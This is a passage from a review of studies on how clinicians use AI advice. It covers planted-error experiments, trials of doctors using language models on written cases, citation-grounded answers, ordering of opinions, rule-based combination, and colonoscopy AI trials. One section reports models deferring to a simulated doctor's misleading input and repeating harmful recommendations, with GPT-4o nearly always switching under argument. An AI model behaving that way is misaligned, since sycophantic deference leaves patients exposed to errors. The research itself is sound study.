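The main objection to these experiments is that the planted errors are too frequent or too strange. Advice was wrong for 30% of the test mammograms and could be wrong in half of the language-model cases, and few hospitals would knowingly use a product that was wrong so often. If the AI in the mammography experiment had been wrong only 5% of the time, and the very experienced radiologists had responded to right and wrong advice as they did, their overall accuracy would have been about 80% rather than 71%.

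These experiments mainly measure how often clinicians resist an error when they meet one, and that rate could be lower when errors are rare. A radiologist who sees a wrong suggestion every few cases has reason to become suspicious, while one who has seen 100 correct suggestions in a row may stop checking. Experiments with frequent planted errors could therefore overstate the total harm an AI does while understating how likely clinicians are to follow any one mistake.

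The artificiality of planted errors could also bias the results in either direction. The invented muscle test in the myasthenia case was a clue that something was wrong, and a more ordinary mistake might have fooled more physicians. But researchers can also plant errors in cases that most clinicians would get right on their own, where following the AI does the most harm. Real AI errors often fall on cases that the clinician would also get wrong, so following them makes less difference.

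The way researchers count errors can make this problem worse. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a simulation with trainee doctors in breast imaging, counted an answer as automation bias whenever it matched the AI's wrong suggestion. Some trainees might have made the same mistake without AI, which a control group would reveal.

*Effects of a Differential Diagnosis List of Artificial Intelligence* used such a control group and did not plant errors. In this Japanese experiment, 22 physicians read 16 cases based on real patients, and half of the physicians also saw an AI's list of ten possible diagnoses for each case. The list left out the correct diagnosis in eight cases. The system really made these errors, but a useful product should make them far less often.

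Real AI errors also mislead clinicians. Nobody planted the wrong labels that misled the endoscopists in the colonoscopy study, or the inaccurate predictions that misled the radiologists studied by Yu and colleagues. Over-reliance is therefore real, and experiments with planted errors don't necessarily exaggerate it, but their percentages can't be used to estimate how often doctors will follow a particular product's mistakes.

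## Randomised studies of doctors using language models on written cases

Image software usually answers one narrow question, such as whether a polyp is an adenoma, but a language model can read a whole patient history and suggest diagnoses, tests and treatments for almost any complaint. Researchers have mostly studied doctors' use of these models with written cases, so that the doctor and the model work from the same text. In an influential trial run in late 2023, access to a model hardly helped doctors, even though the model alone scored much higher than they did. In the 2026 studies, doctors gained more from AI but still tended to do worse than the AI alone.

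### GPT-4 and six diagnostic cases

*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial with 50 US physicians, 26 of them attendings (fully trained) and 24 residents (still in specialist training). All of them could consult their usual resources, such as Google, and half could also use GPT-4, then one of the strongest language models. Each physician had an hour to work through up to six cases. The cases described real patients but had never been published, so GPT-4 could not have learned the answers in training.

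For each case, the physicians named three possible diagnoses, listed the findings for and against each, chose the most likely one, and proposed up to three next steps. Graders who didn't know which group a physician was in scored the answers. They gave one point for each plausible diagnosis, up to two points for the findings that supported it, and up to two for the findings against it. They gave the final choice two points if it was the best answer and one if it was only plausible. Because the findings were worth up to 12 points and the final diagnosis only two, a score of 76% does not mean that a physician diagnosed 76% of the cases correctly.

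Physicians' median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it. The adjusted difference was 2 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −4 to 8. *Augmentation or erosion?* notes that this interval excludes a large benefit but not a modest one. The result for the final diagnosis was also uncertain. Physicians with GPT-4 had 1.9 times the odds of an answer that was at least partly correct, but the interval ran from 0.9 to 4.0.

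Goh and colleagues also gave the cases to GPT-4 alone, three times each. Its median score was 92%, and it scored an estimated 16 percentage points higher than physicians without GPT-4 (95% interval 2 to 30). This comparison was exploratory. The researchers had chosen the number of participants to compare the two groups of physicians, and they did not adjust the secondary results for the number of comparisons. GPT-4's score also comes from only six cases. Running each case three times shows how much its answers vary, but not how well it would do on other cases.

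The prompts may explain part of the gap. The researchers refined their prompts over several rounds and, when testing GPT-4 on its own, gave it the whole case with all the questions. The physicians had no training in writing prompts, and 14 of the 50 had used a language model at most once. A physician who asks GPT-4 about one symptom gets help with that symptom rather than a complete set of answers. The scoring also rewarded thoroughness, which is easier for a language model than for a doctor who spends about nine minutes on a case.

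There is weak evidence that inexperience with language models mattered. Among physicians who used them more than once a month, those with GPT-4 scored 5 points higher than those without it (interval −7 to 16). Among the rest, those with GPT-4 scored half a point lower (−8 to 7). The intervals overlap too much to show that GPT-4's effect differed between the two groups. Physicians may also have dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted their first impression, but the trial did not test this or any other explanation.

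### The follow-up trial on management

The same research group then tested management, meaning decisions about treatment, further tests and follow-up. In *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks* (2025), 92 physicians worked through five cases, receiving the information in stages. Those with GPT-4 scored 43.0% on average, compared with 35.7% for those without it. After adjustment, the difference was 6.5 points (95% interval 2.7 to 10.2). GPT-4 alone scored 43.7%, about the same as the physicians who used it.

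Some of the benefit came from writing longer answers. After the researchers adjusted for answer length, the difference fell to 3.7 points, which was still statistically significant. The scoring did not penalise wrong suggestions, so physicians could gain points, but not lose them, by copying extra ideas from GPT-4. A separate assessment of potential harm found little difference between the groups, which makes it less likely that the higher scores came with more dangerous advice.

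It isn't clear why GPT-4 helped in this trial and not in the first. *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care* suggests that the tasks, the available information, the scoring or the way physicians used the model could be responsible. The size of the model's lead doesn't explain the difference well, because GPT-4 outscored unaided physicians by much more on the diagnostic cases, where its help made little difference, than on the management cases, where physicians using it did about as well as the model alone.

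### GPT-5.4 and questions for specialists

*First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025, revised 2026) tested a much newer model on 100 cases from ten specialties. The cases came from messages in which primary care doctors at Stanford had asked specialists for advice. The researchers changed details that could identify patients, and specialists checked the results. Like the follow-up trial, this study is mainly about management, although the task includes choosing the right diagnostic tests.

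The participants were 101 attending physicians in general fields such as family and internal medicine. Each wrote plans for six cases. For two cases they could use conventional resources but no AI, for two they could also chat with GPT-5.4, and for two they could use any resource, including other AI products. Because every physician worked under all three conditions, differences in ability between physicians were less likely to distort the results. The researchers varied the order of the conditions, but what a physician learned from the AI could still have affected their work on later cases.

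To score the plans, specialists and other physicians had rated 4,249 possible actions from 1 to 9. A plan lost credit for including a harmful action or omitting a necessary one, and potentially severe errors counted 24 times as much as mild ones. The final score, called F1, combines precision and recall. Precision is the weighted share of the plan's recommendations that were appropriate, and recall is the weighted share of the appropriate actions that the plan included. The formula is

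F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

A plan with 90% precision and 50% recall would have an F1 score of 64%, below the simple average of 70%, because F1 penalises a gap between the two measures. Any plan with a severe error scored zero for that case. Physicians therefore could not raise their scores by listing every idea the AI gave them, which was possible in the GPT-4 management trial.

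Physicians scored significantly higher in both conditions that allowed AI than with conventional resources alone. But Wu and colleagues describe the gains as modest, and physicians using AI still scored below leading models working alone.

Part of the reason is that many physicians barely used the AI. The difference was larger between physicians who had used AI and those who had not. That comparison is less reliable than the randomised one, because skilled physicians may have been more likely to use AI, or physicians may have skipped it on certain kinds of case. Physicians who chatted with GPT-5.4 typically sent one message per case, and those who sent more did not score higher. Longer conversations may still help, since physicians may have asked more questions about cases they found difficult.

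Physicians also often left out valuable recommendations that GPT-5.4 had given them. Wu and colleagues calculated that if the physicians had included these, their plans would have scored higher than both their actual plans and the AI's. This suggests that physicians and the AI each produced useful recommendations that the other did not. But the calculation uses the experts' ratings to decide which recommendations to add, and a physician in a clinic, who has no such ratings, could adopt harmful suggestions along with the good ones.

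The scoring may also have favoured the AI. Eight language models generated the list of possible actions, which experts then rated, so a good idea that occurred to a physician but to none of the models would earn no credit. Another language model graded the plans, and it could count an action as missing if the physician had implied it without writing it down. Its grades agreed with physicians' grades about as well as physicians' grades agreed with each other, so gross errors are unlikely. Some of the AI's advantage could still come from writing out steps that doctors take for granted.

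These models still make serious errors that supervising doctors need to catch. Following a model's recommendations directly carried a risk of severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, depending on the system, compared with 37% for doing nothing. More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions. An omission, like a cancer that an AI fails to mark, may be harder for a supervisor to notice than a bad suggestion.

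### Saving time without gaining accuracy

In a randomised trial in rheumatology, Prof. Valmed, a language-model system certified in the European Union, saved doctors time without raising their accuracy. A clinic could use that time to see more patients, although the result is neither augmentation nor synergy.

Language models do not always save time. In the diagnostic trial by Goh and colleagues, physicians with GPT-4 spent an estimated 82 seconds less on each case, a difference that could be due to chance. In the management trial, physicians with GPT-4 spent 119 seconds more. They may have used some of the extra time to think, but the benefit remained after the researchers adjusted for time spent.

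### Dermatologists and an AI that cites its sources

Unlike the studies above, *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) separates the cases in which doctors were right to reject the AI's advice from those in which they should have accepted it. In the study, 46 physicians working in dermatology in 21 countries each answered 16 multiple-choice questions, mostly about diagnosis and treatment. They first answered each question alone, then saw the answer and supporting passages from an AI called CORA, and could then change their own answer.

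CORA searches a medical library before it answers. One language model plans the search, checks whether the retrieved passages are sufficient, and searches again if they are not. A second model then answers the question using the passages and lists the ones it used. The physicians judged whether each listed passage contained enough information to support CORA's answer. The researchers told them to ignore whether they thought the answer was correct.

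The physicians answered 70.8% of the questions correctly on their own and 82.6% with CORA. Of the 46 physicians, 37 improved, eight stayed the same and one got worse. There was no control group, so some of the improvement could have come from physicians reconsidering their answers. That seems to explain little of it, because CORA had given the right answer in all 110 cases where a physician corrected a wrong one. When the physician and CORA were both wrong at first, the physician never ended up with the right answer, although these may have been the hardest questions.

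The published counts are detailed enough to fill in the table used earlier for the hypothetical clinician and AI.

| | CORA right | CORA wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physician right at first | 473 | 48 | 521 |
| Physician wrong at first | 171 | 44 | 215 |
| Total | 644 | 92 | 736 |

CORA alone was right on 644 of the 736 answers (87.5%), and choosing the correct answer whenever CORA and the physician disagreed would have raised the total to 692 (94%). The physicians finished with 608. They accepted CORA's correct advice in 110 of the 171 cases where they had first been wrong (64.3%), and kept their own correct answer in 31 of the 48 cases where CORA was wrong (64.6%). Adding these to the 473 answers that both initially got right gives 614, six more than the physicians' final total. The difference appears to come from physicians abandoning correct answers that CORA shared.

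The physicians had some ability to tell good advice from bad, since they abandoned their answer in 64% of cases when CORA was right and they were wrong, but in only 35% when the reverse was true. They still scored below CORA because they rejected 61 of its correct answers and kept only 31 of their own correct answers when it was wrong. Keeping all of their own correct answers would not have closed the gap unless they had also accepted more of CORA's. Given the number they did keep, they would have had to accept CORA's answer in more than 82% of the cases where it was right and they were wrong to beat it, even without the six unexplained losses. These physicians lost more correct answers through under-reliance than through the false reliance that the paper's title emphasises.

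### How citations affected reliance

The risk of over-reliance is clearer when we split the disagreements by whether the physician thought at least one citation supported CORA's answer. The table covers only cases in which either the physician or CORA, but not both, was right at first. The last two columns compare the physicians' final answers with the results of always following CORA.

| Citation judged supportive | Uptake of correct advice | Resistance to wrong advice | Physicians finally right | Right if they always followed CORA |
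|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 93 of 121 (77%) | 8 of 23 (35%) | 101 of 144 | 121 of 144 |
| No | 17 of 50 (34%) | 23 of 25 (92%) | 40 of 75 | 50 of 75 |
| All | 110 of 171 (64%) | 31 of 48 (65%) | 141 of 219 | 171 of 219 |

When physicians saw no supporting citation, they seldom changed their answer. This protected them from CORA's mistakes, but it also meant they rejected most of its correct advice. When they saw a supporting citation, they adopted CORA's answer in 77% of cases when it was right, and abandoned their own correct answer in 65% when it was wrong. A supportive citation seems to have made them more willing to switch without making them much better at recognising an error.

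It was reasonable for the physicians to consider the citations, since CORA was right in 84% of these disagreements when they saw support for its answer and in 67% when they did not. But a physician who knew only these figures should have followed CORA in both situations, though with less confidence in the second. Instead, the physicians changed their answers about 75% of the time when they saw support and 25% when they did not. They received no feedback, so they had little chance to learn that CORA was usually right even when its citations were unconvincing.

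Chanda and colleagues call the danger "grounding miscalibration", meaning that an answer looks better supported than it is. A passage can be about the right disease or drug but lack the fact needed to answer the question. A physician who checks the source may feel they have verified the answer when they have only confirmed that the passage is on the right topic. CORA made these mistakes itself, whereas in some experiments researchers planted the errors.

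The study doesn't establish that the citations caused the change in behaviour, because Chanda and colleagues did not randomly assign supportive and unsupportive citations. The physicians judged the citations after seeing CORA's answer, so those who already found the answer plausible may have been more inclined to think that a passage supported it. The figures for wrong advice are also imprecise because they rest on only 48 decisions. The 95% interval for resistance runs from 17% to 53% with supportive citations and from 79% to 100% without them. The difference is too large to dismiss as chance, but to show what caused it, an experiment would have to vary the citations and the correctness of the answers separately.

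The choice of questions also favoured CORA. The researchers drew them from sets of exam questions and kept only those for which CORA rated the evidence it had found as sufficient, fewer than half of the original set. CORA might be less accurate on a dermatologist's own questions, and the physicians might then be right to reject its advice more often.

### What the doctor adds when the model is better

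Early work with GPT-4 raised the question of why doctors did not benefit more from it, but as models improve, it matters more to ask what the doctor adds. On the follow-up trial's management cases, GPT-4 alone did no better than the physicians who used it. According to epocrates, a medical reference service, a newer model in a later study scored a median of 89% on management cases, compared with 41% for physicians using GPT-4 and 34% for physicians with conventional resources. The physician figures match the medians from the earlier trial, so the later study apparently compared the new model with physicians who had used the old one. The result shows how far models have advanced, but not what physicians would score with the new model's help.

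Better models also make synergy harder. Suppose that an AI is right on 950 of 1,000 cases and a doctor on 770, and that the doctor is right on 25 of the AI's 50 errors. The AI is then right on 205 cases that the doctor gets wrong. If the doctor accepts correct advice and resists wrong advice at the rates in the CORA study, the two together will get about 893 right, which is 123 more than the doctor alone but 57 fewer than the AI alone. Even a doctor who rejected the AI's wrong advice in all 25 cases would have to accept its correct advice in more than 88% of the 205 to beat it.

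Some physicians conclude that human supervision may soon do more harm than good on certain tasks. epocrates' *Will AI alone best physician-AI collaboration?* (2026) summarises a *JAMA* article by Emanuel and colleagues, who think AI alone will probably surpass physicians, with or without AI, at five tasks, including diagnosis and choosing tests. They make an exception for radiology, where they say AI alone has not reliably beaten physicians. That exception is debatable, because in the prostate study by Twilt and colleagues, the AI alone did better than radiologists working with or without it.

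The argument is strongest for tasks where the AI already has all the relevant information, as in vignettes. epocrates points out that nearly all the evidence comes from vignettes and simulations, and that the exchange of information between a model and its user is a known weak point. It also notes that two of the four authors have commercial interests in autonomous care. But many of the studies used models that are now outdated, so they may understate what AI alone can do.

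Microsoft's study of its MAI-DxO system, first released in 2025, comes somewhat closer to a real consultation, because the system has to ask for information and order tests step by step. The study compares the AI alone with generalist doctors in a simulation. The doctors had to work without search engines or other outside help, so the comparison probably understates how well they would do in ordinary practice, and it doesn't measure how well they would do with the AI.

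A second AI could take over some of the checking that doctors now do. Wu and colleagues found that having one language model revise another's advice, or combine advice from several, could improve the result, although some combinations made it worse. If a second model catches most of the errors a doctor would catch, there is less reason for a doctor to review every answer. Doctors would still need to examine patients, obtain information the models lack and take responsibility for decisions, tasks that scores on written cases don't measure.

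## Experiments on when and how the AI's opinion is shown

Doctors often reject an AI's correct advice, and a better AI would not necessarily change this. Some researchers have therefore kept the AI the same and varied whether the doctor or the AI gives an opinion first, what the screen shows besides the AI's answer, and who or what combines the two opinions.

### Whether the doctor or the AI goes first

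After GPT-4 barely helped physicians in the trial by Goh and colleagues, some of the same researchers tested a more structured way of using it. The new study, *From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, preprint 2025, journal version 2026), gave 70 US physicians the same six cases as the earlier trial and scored their answers in the same way. The researchers gave GPT-4 standing instructions to analyse each case, compare its diagnoses with the physician's, and comment on where the two agreed and disagreed. The physician could then discuss the case with it.

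The researchers randomly assigned sessions of up to five physicians to one of two procedures. In the first-opinion group, physicians pasted the case into the system and saw its analysis before answering. In the second-opinion group, physicians first answered using conventional resources such as Google, then pasted the case and their answers into the system, read its response, and kept or revised their answers.

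| Condition | Physicians | Completed cases | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional resources | 43 | 146 | 75% |
| AI as second opinion | 43 | 146 | 82% |
| AI as first opinion | 27 | 108 | 85% |
| AI alone | none | 30 | 87% |

The paper's abstract gives 90% for the AI alone, which appears to be the median. Physicians scored higher with either procedure than with conventional resources, and the 3-point difference between the two procedures could be due to chance (95% interval −1.7 to 7.6). On the final diagnosis and next steps, which matter most to a patient, physicians who saw the AI's analysis first scored 8.9 points higher (1.1 to 16). After physicians consulted the AI for a second opinion, their scores for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12.

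The first two rows of the table describe the same 43 people, because the researchers used the second-opinion group's initial answers as the baseline. Some of that group's improvement may come from looking at the case again. Everett and colleagues attribute the better result in this trial than in the earlier one to their instructions, since GPT-4 alone scored about the same in both. That is plausible, but no group used ordinary ChatGPT, and these physicians had more experience with such tools than those in the earlier trial.

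Seeing the AI's opinion first can cause anchoring, which means giving too much weight to whatever one considered first. Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) studied this in *Who Goes First?* with 19 veterinary radiologists, who checked 40 X-rays of dogs for 33 possible findings. Some saw the AI's output with the X-ray, while the others had to record provisional answers before seeing it. Those who answered first agreed with the AI less often and rarely revised their answers. When they disagreed with it, they were less likely to ask for a colleague's opinion. Seeing the AI's output with the X-ray improved accuracy only slightly, because the radiologists accepted more of its errors as well as more of its correct answers.

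If committing to an answer makes doctors less willing to switch, it lowers their uptake of correct advice and raises their resistance to wrong advice. In the earlier example of 1,000 cases, only the AI was right in 160 and only the clinician in 80, so resistance would have to rise by two percentage points to offset each point of lost uptake. In the later example with a stronger AI, the figures were 205 and 25, and resistance would have to rise by about eight points. Asking doctors to commit first would therefore reduce accuracy more as the AI improves, unless it also made them better at telling good advice from bad.

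In *Designing AI-Based Work Processes*, Yin, Ngiam and colleagues (2025) had physicians think aloud while diagnosing cases. Physicians who received no advice from the AI were the least accurate, and those who received it after making an initial diagnosis were the most accurate. The latter group also considered the clinical information more thoroughly, engaged more with the AI's reasoning, and were better at telling its correct advice from its mistakes. Some doctors may still dislike receiving advice late. *The Devil's Advocate*, which describes an experiment with 30 specialists in rehabilitation medicine, argues that late advice makes contradictions more obvious and can threaten senior experts' professional identity.

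### Serial and concurrent use among junior doctors

Huang, Ling and colleagues (2026), in *Human–AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent*, compared the two orders on 82 difficult cases of hormonal and related disorders. Their AI, PULSE, is a language model that searches the medical literature before giving a diagnosis. Its first choice was correct in 57.3% of cases, compared with an average of 34.6% for junior specialists working alone.

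Five junior specialists diagnosed each case alone, then reconsidered it after seeing PULSE's answer (serial use). Their final accuracy ranged from 47.6% to 56.1%. Three other junior specialists and three residents saw PULSE's answer together with the case (concurrent use). Accuracy ranged from 45.1% to 59.8% for these specialists and from 48.8% to 62.2% for the residents.

The serial group corrected between 35.4% and 47.2% of their initial errors. These percentages understate how often specialists took up PULSE's correct diagnoses, because they include cases that PULSE also got wrong. A typical junior specialist began with about 53 wrong diagnoses and corrected roughly 22. The published outcomes imply that each specialist in the serial group finished with four to ten wrong diagnoses where PULSE was right. They therefore probably corrected around 70% to 85% of the cases that they first got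 wrong and PULSE got right. But these specialists finished with the correct diagnosis on at most three of the 35 cases that PULSE got wrong, and none of them scored higher than PULSE.

In the concurrent group, at least one specialist and one resident outscored PULSE, by two and four cases respectively. These margins are too small to rule out chance. This group also agreed with PULSE less than the serial group did, the opposite of what happened with the veterinary radiologists. Huang and colleagues suggest that early access gives doctors more possibilities to consider while leaving them free to judge for themselves. The study can't establish this, because the two groups contained different people with different levels of training. But it shows that having doctors judge a case before they see the AI's opinion doesn't always keep their final judgement independent.

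### How a doctor's first guess changes the AI's answer

A doctor's diagnoses can also anchor a language model that reads them before giving its own. Everett and colleagues examined 58 cases from their trial. The AI's list included all three of the physician's initial diagnoses in 48% of the second-opinion cases, compared with 3% of the first-opinion cases, where the AI hadn't seen the physician's answers. This happened even though the researchers had told the system to disregard those answers during its own analysis. A physician who received such a list could easily mistake the repeated diagnoses for independent confirmation.

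Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026), in *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, tested how a doctor's input changes an AI's analysis of 61 case records from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. They used eight models, some set to do different amounts of reasoning before answering, for a total of 21 versions. Each version analysed each case alone, then again after reading a simulated doctor's diagnoses and proposed next steps. The expert input included the correct diagnosis, while the misleading input left it out and recommended some harmful steps.

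Expert input raised the share of lists that included the correct diagnosis by an average of 20.4 percentage points, and misleading input lowered it by 5.4 points. A model could achieve the improvement by copying a diagnosis the doctor already had, which makes it less useful. The loss affects doctors who have missed the diagnosis and most need an independent opinion. The loss was 29.8 points for GPT-4o, an older model, and 10.4 for GPT-5 without extra reasoning. With more reasoning, GPT-5 lost only 1.7 to 4.4 points, and one version of Gemini 3 Pro lost nothing. Extra reasoning did not consistently reduce the loss for the Claude models.

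The researchers also had the simulated doctor argue with the models. GPT-4o switched its diagnosis every time when it was wrong and the doctor argued for the correct one, and 97% of the time when it was right and the doctor argued for a plausible alternative. Persuading GPT-4o is therefore almost no evidence that the doctor is right, since it multiplies the odds of that by only 1.03 (100 divided by 97). GPT-5 at its highest reasoning setting switched 26.3% of the time when the doctor was right and about 6.2% of the time when the doctor was wrong. It rejected most arguments for the correct diagnosis, but persuading it would multiply the doctor's odds of being right by about four.

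Lopez and colleagues tested some remedies on the models, but not on clinicians. One was to add a statement such as "I am not confident in my reasoning" to the doctor's message. On GPT-5, this removed the loss from misleading input and kept the improvement from expert input, but it did not reliably stop the model from repeating the most dangerous recommendations. Another was to run each model 20 times and keep only the next steps that appeared in more than half of the runs. Across all the models, this reduced the share of potentially fatal recommendations they repeated from 32.1% to 5.3%, but it also removed about a fifth of the expert's helpful suggestions. A simpler precaution is to get the AI's analysis before telling it what the doctor thinks. The doctor can still write down a diagnosis first, as long as the AI doesn't see it.

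### Confidence scores and explanations

A confidence score could show doctors which advice to doubt, as visible signs of uncertainty in the polyp software's output may have done for the endoscopists. This works only if answers marked 80% are right about 80% of the time. The veterinary radiologists saw a percentage for every finding, but Fogliato and colleagues had to warn them that it might not match how often the finding was present. Doctors need to learn what such a figure means in practice before they can weigh it properly.

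Showing clinicians an exact probability has not reliably helped them. In Agarwal and colleagues' study, radiologists saw a probability for each finding but were no more accurate on average. Readers in Tschandl and colleagues' study did benefit from seeing a probability for every diagnosis, but they also learned more about the possible diagnoses from that display, so the experiment doesn't show that seeing the AI's confidence made the difference.

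The trial that came closest to testing reliability warnings showed physicians with AI training a traffic light for each recommendation. Their scores improved, but they also saw ChatGPT's benchmark accuracy, so the traffic light alone may not explain the improvement. The traffic light also did not reflect ChatGPT's own confidence. None of these experiments compared clinicians who saw only an AI's answer with clinicians who saw the same answer and its confidence score.

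There is weaker evidence that explanations help. In a 2024 experiment by Chanda and colleagues, *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, 116 clinicians judged whether each image showed a melanoma or a mole, first on their own, then with the AI's diagnosis, and finally with an explanation that named the features the AI had detected and marked them on the image. In a re-analysis, Berger and colleagues found that clinicians were no more accurate with the explanations than with the AI's diagnosis alone. Because the explanation always came last, any benefit from practice would have made explanations look more helpful. But clinicians may also have been reluctant to change their answer after committing to one twice.

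Explanations also failed to protect clinicians from the biased model in the experiment by Jabbour and colleagues. Explanations can make doctors more willing to agree with advice without improving it. Bokov, Panin and colleagues (2026), in *AI Consilium*, cite a 2023 study in which explanations written by a language model increased physicians' agreement with the diagnoses they saw, even though the explanations contained significant errors. The citations in the CORA study may have had a similar effect. An explanation is useful only if it is less convincing when the AI is wrong, and none of these experiments shows that this reliably happens.

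### Showing advice only some of the time

Software can also withhold its opinion in uncertain cases. The polyp software does this by displaying "no-prediction", but Reverberi and colleagues did not compare it with a version that always gives a label. The simulation by Agarwal and colleagues, which divided X-rays between radiologists and the AI, supports the general idea that some advice is better not shown.

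Pranav Rajpurkar, one of the researchers behind that experiment, has proposed using AI more selectively, according to *Third annual transplant AI symposium*. The AI would read the cases on which it is confident, and clinicians would read the rest, seeing its opinion only when they were unsure. They would have to form their own opinion and report their uncertainty first. This would direct help to the doctors who benefited most in the X-ray experiment, but a doctor who was confidently wrong would get none. The proposal is based on how radiologists responded to ordinary AI assistance, and researchers would still need to test how radiologists behave when they can infer something from not being shown advice.

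### Combining opinions by rule

A computer can combine the doctor's and the AI's opinions with a fixed rule, so that the doctor doesn't have to weigh the AI's opinion. Zöller and colleagues did this with 40,762 lists of diagnoses that physicians had submitted for 2,133 written cases, and with lists from five language models. A program first matched different names for the same disease. It then scored each diagnosis on a list by dividing the weight of the list's source by the diagnosis's position, added up each diagnosis's scores from all sources, and ranked the diagnoses by their totals.

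Suppose a physician has a weight of 1 and a model has a weight of 1.2. The physician lists diagnosis A first and D second, while the model lists C, B and A in that order. Diagnosis A gets 1 point from the physician and 0.4 from the model (1.2 divided by 3), for a total of 1.4. The model's first choice, C, gets only 1.2. The physician's first choice wins, even though the model has more weight, because it is also on the model's list.

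The researchers learned the real weights from one part of the cases and tested the rule on the rest. Each model had its own weight, but all physicians shared one because many had diagnosed only a few cases. Combining one physician with one model gave more accurate results than either alone, an effect called synergy. Adding a physician improved even the best model, although most models were more accurate than the average physician.

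The rule works partly because there are many more ways to be wrong than right. Suppose a doctor names the correct disease in 50% of cases and an AI in 60%, and that their errors are independent. On a yes-or-no question, they would both be right in 30% of cases and both wrong in 20%, so an answer they agreed on would be right 60% of the time. If their wrong answers were spread evenly over 100 diseases, they would agree on a wrong one in only 0.2% of cases, and an answer they agreed on would be right 99% of the time. Real mistakes cluster around diseases that resemble each other, so the effect is smaller. But Zöller and colleagues found that physicians and models rarely made the same wrong first choice, while different models shared their mistakes more often, so a physician can add something that another model would not.

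A rule for combining the clinician's and the AI's answers can't achieve synergy if each answer is only a yes or a no. The same is true of a clinician who knows only how accurate each of them is overall. The rule needs information that distinguishes one disagreement from another, such as a ranking, a confidence level or a third opinion. A clinician who sees the AI's list has similar information, but may overrate their own judgement or count the same evidence twice. The rule uses weights based on past results, and the clinician and the AI can't influence each other before their answers are combined.

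Confidence can serve the same purpose as a ranking. *Deep learning-based automated detection of fetal corpus callosum abnormalities in prenatal ultrasound* averaged an AI's probability with a clinician's confidence that a fetus lacked the bundle of nerve fibres connecting the two halves of the brain. The AI's figure made up 70% of the average for junior clinicians and 50% for senior ones. If the AI gives 40% and a senior clinician gives 90%, the average is 65%, so the clinician's more confident opinion prevails. The combined opinions of the AI and senior clinicians scored 98.1%, compared with 96.8% for the clinicians alone and an average of 97% for the AI alone. With only 100 test cases, these differences could easily be due to chance.

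### Adding a second person instead

In the tiebreaker procedure that Berger and colleagues simulated on the colonoscopy data, another person gives the third opinion. They tested it on ten datasets, four of them medical, and it was more accurate than AI advice in all ten. In two skin-cancer datasets, it was more accurate by 3.3 and 4.7 percentage points, but the second dataset had only 20 dermatologists and the interval for the 4.7-point difference includes zero.

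Comparing how people and tiebreakers settled disagreements across the ten datasets helps explain why tiebreaking worked. People who received AI advice accepted it in 34% of the disagreements where it was right and rejected it in 80% of those where it was wrong. Tiebreakers sided with the AI in 71% of the disagreements where it was right and against it in 47% of those where it was wrong.

Berger and colleagues measure the ability to tell good advice from bad with a quantity called d′ (d-prime):

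d′ = z(share of correct advice accepted) − z(share of wrong advice accepted)

Here, z converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve, with 50% at zero. Someone who accepts good and bad advice equally often has a d′ of zero. The published averages give a d′ of about 0.43 for people with advice and 0.48 for tiebreakers, so the tiebreakers were hardly better at telling when the AI was right. They did better mainly because they sided with the AI more often, and the AI was right in most disagreements.

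In 1,000 cases, the AI would be right in about 210 disagreements and wrong in 130. At the rates above, people with advice would settle 175 of these 340 disagreements correctly, and tiebreakers would settle 210, the same number as always following the AI. On average, the procedure therefore recovers most of what people lose by rejecting good advice, but its gain over the AI alone is close to zero. It may still suit a hospital that wants at least one doctor to support every diagnosis and can afford the second opinion.

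Zöller and colleagues and Berger and colleagues both combined answers that people had already given, so nobody had to accept the result while treating a patient. Zöller and colleagues suggest testing whether doctors become more accurate when they see the combined list. A doctor who sees the list could still reject the correct diagnosis, which is the problem that the rule avoids. The models that Zöller and colleagues used date from 2023 and early 2024. The best of them gained the least from adding a physician, so the benefit may be smaller with today's models.

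## Randomised trials of AI during live colonoscopy

Most of the experiments described so far used stored images or written cases, so nobody's treatment depended on the answers. In a live colonoscopy, the endoscopist must find polyps and decide what to remove during the procedure. Researchers have run dozens of randomised trials of polyp-marking software (CADe) under these conditions. On average, endoscopists find more adenomas with the software, but most of the extra adenomas are tiny, and expert panels disagree about whether this benefits patients. Researchers have also tested software that classifies polyps (CADx) during live procedures, and one trial compared AI-assisted endoscopists with the AI alone.

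### Parallel and tandem trials

In a parallel trial, researchers randomly assign each patient to a colonoscopy with or without CADe and compare the adenoma detection rate (ADR) of the two groups. Random assignment makes the groups similar if they are large enough. The trial needs about 590 patients per group for an 80% chance of detecting a rise in ADR from 37% to 45%, and about 2,300 per group for the same chance of detecting a rise half as large.

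In a tandem trial, each patient has two colonoscopies in a row, one with CADe and one without, in random order. The second examination shows what the first one missed:

miss rate = adenomas found only in the second pass / adenomas found in both passes together

Two tandem trials from 2022 found large differences in miss rates with and without AI. *Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Miss Rate of Colorectal Neoplasia* (Wallace, Sharma and colleagues, 2022) covered 230 patients at eight centres in Italy, the UK and the US. *Deep Learning Computer-aided Polyp Detection Reduces Adenoma Miss Rate* (2022) reported the CADeT-CS trial of 223 patients at four US centres, in which the same endoscopist performed both passes.

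| | Wallace, AI first | Wallace, AI second | CADeT-CS, AI first | CADeT-CS, AI second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Miss rate | 15.5% | 32.4% | 20.1% | 31.3% |
| Adenomas per patient, first pass | 1.79 | 1.46 | 1.19 | 0.90 |
| ADR, first pass | 62% | 61% | 50% | 44% |

In the trial by Wallace and colleagues, AI helped most with lesions that are easy to overlook. The miss rate for flat lesions was 16.8% when endoscopists used AI in the first examination and 45.8% when they used it in the second. For lesions of five millimetres or less, the rates were 15.9% and 35.8%. In CADeT-CS, endoscopists also missed fewer sessile serrated lesions when they used AI first, but the two groups had only 33 of these lesions in total.

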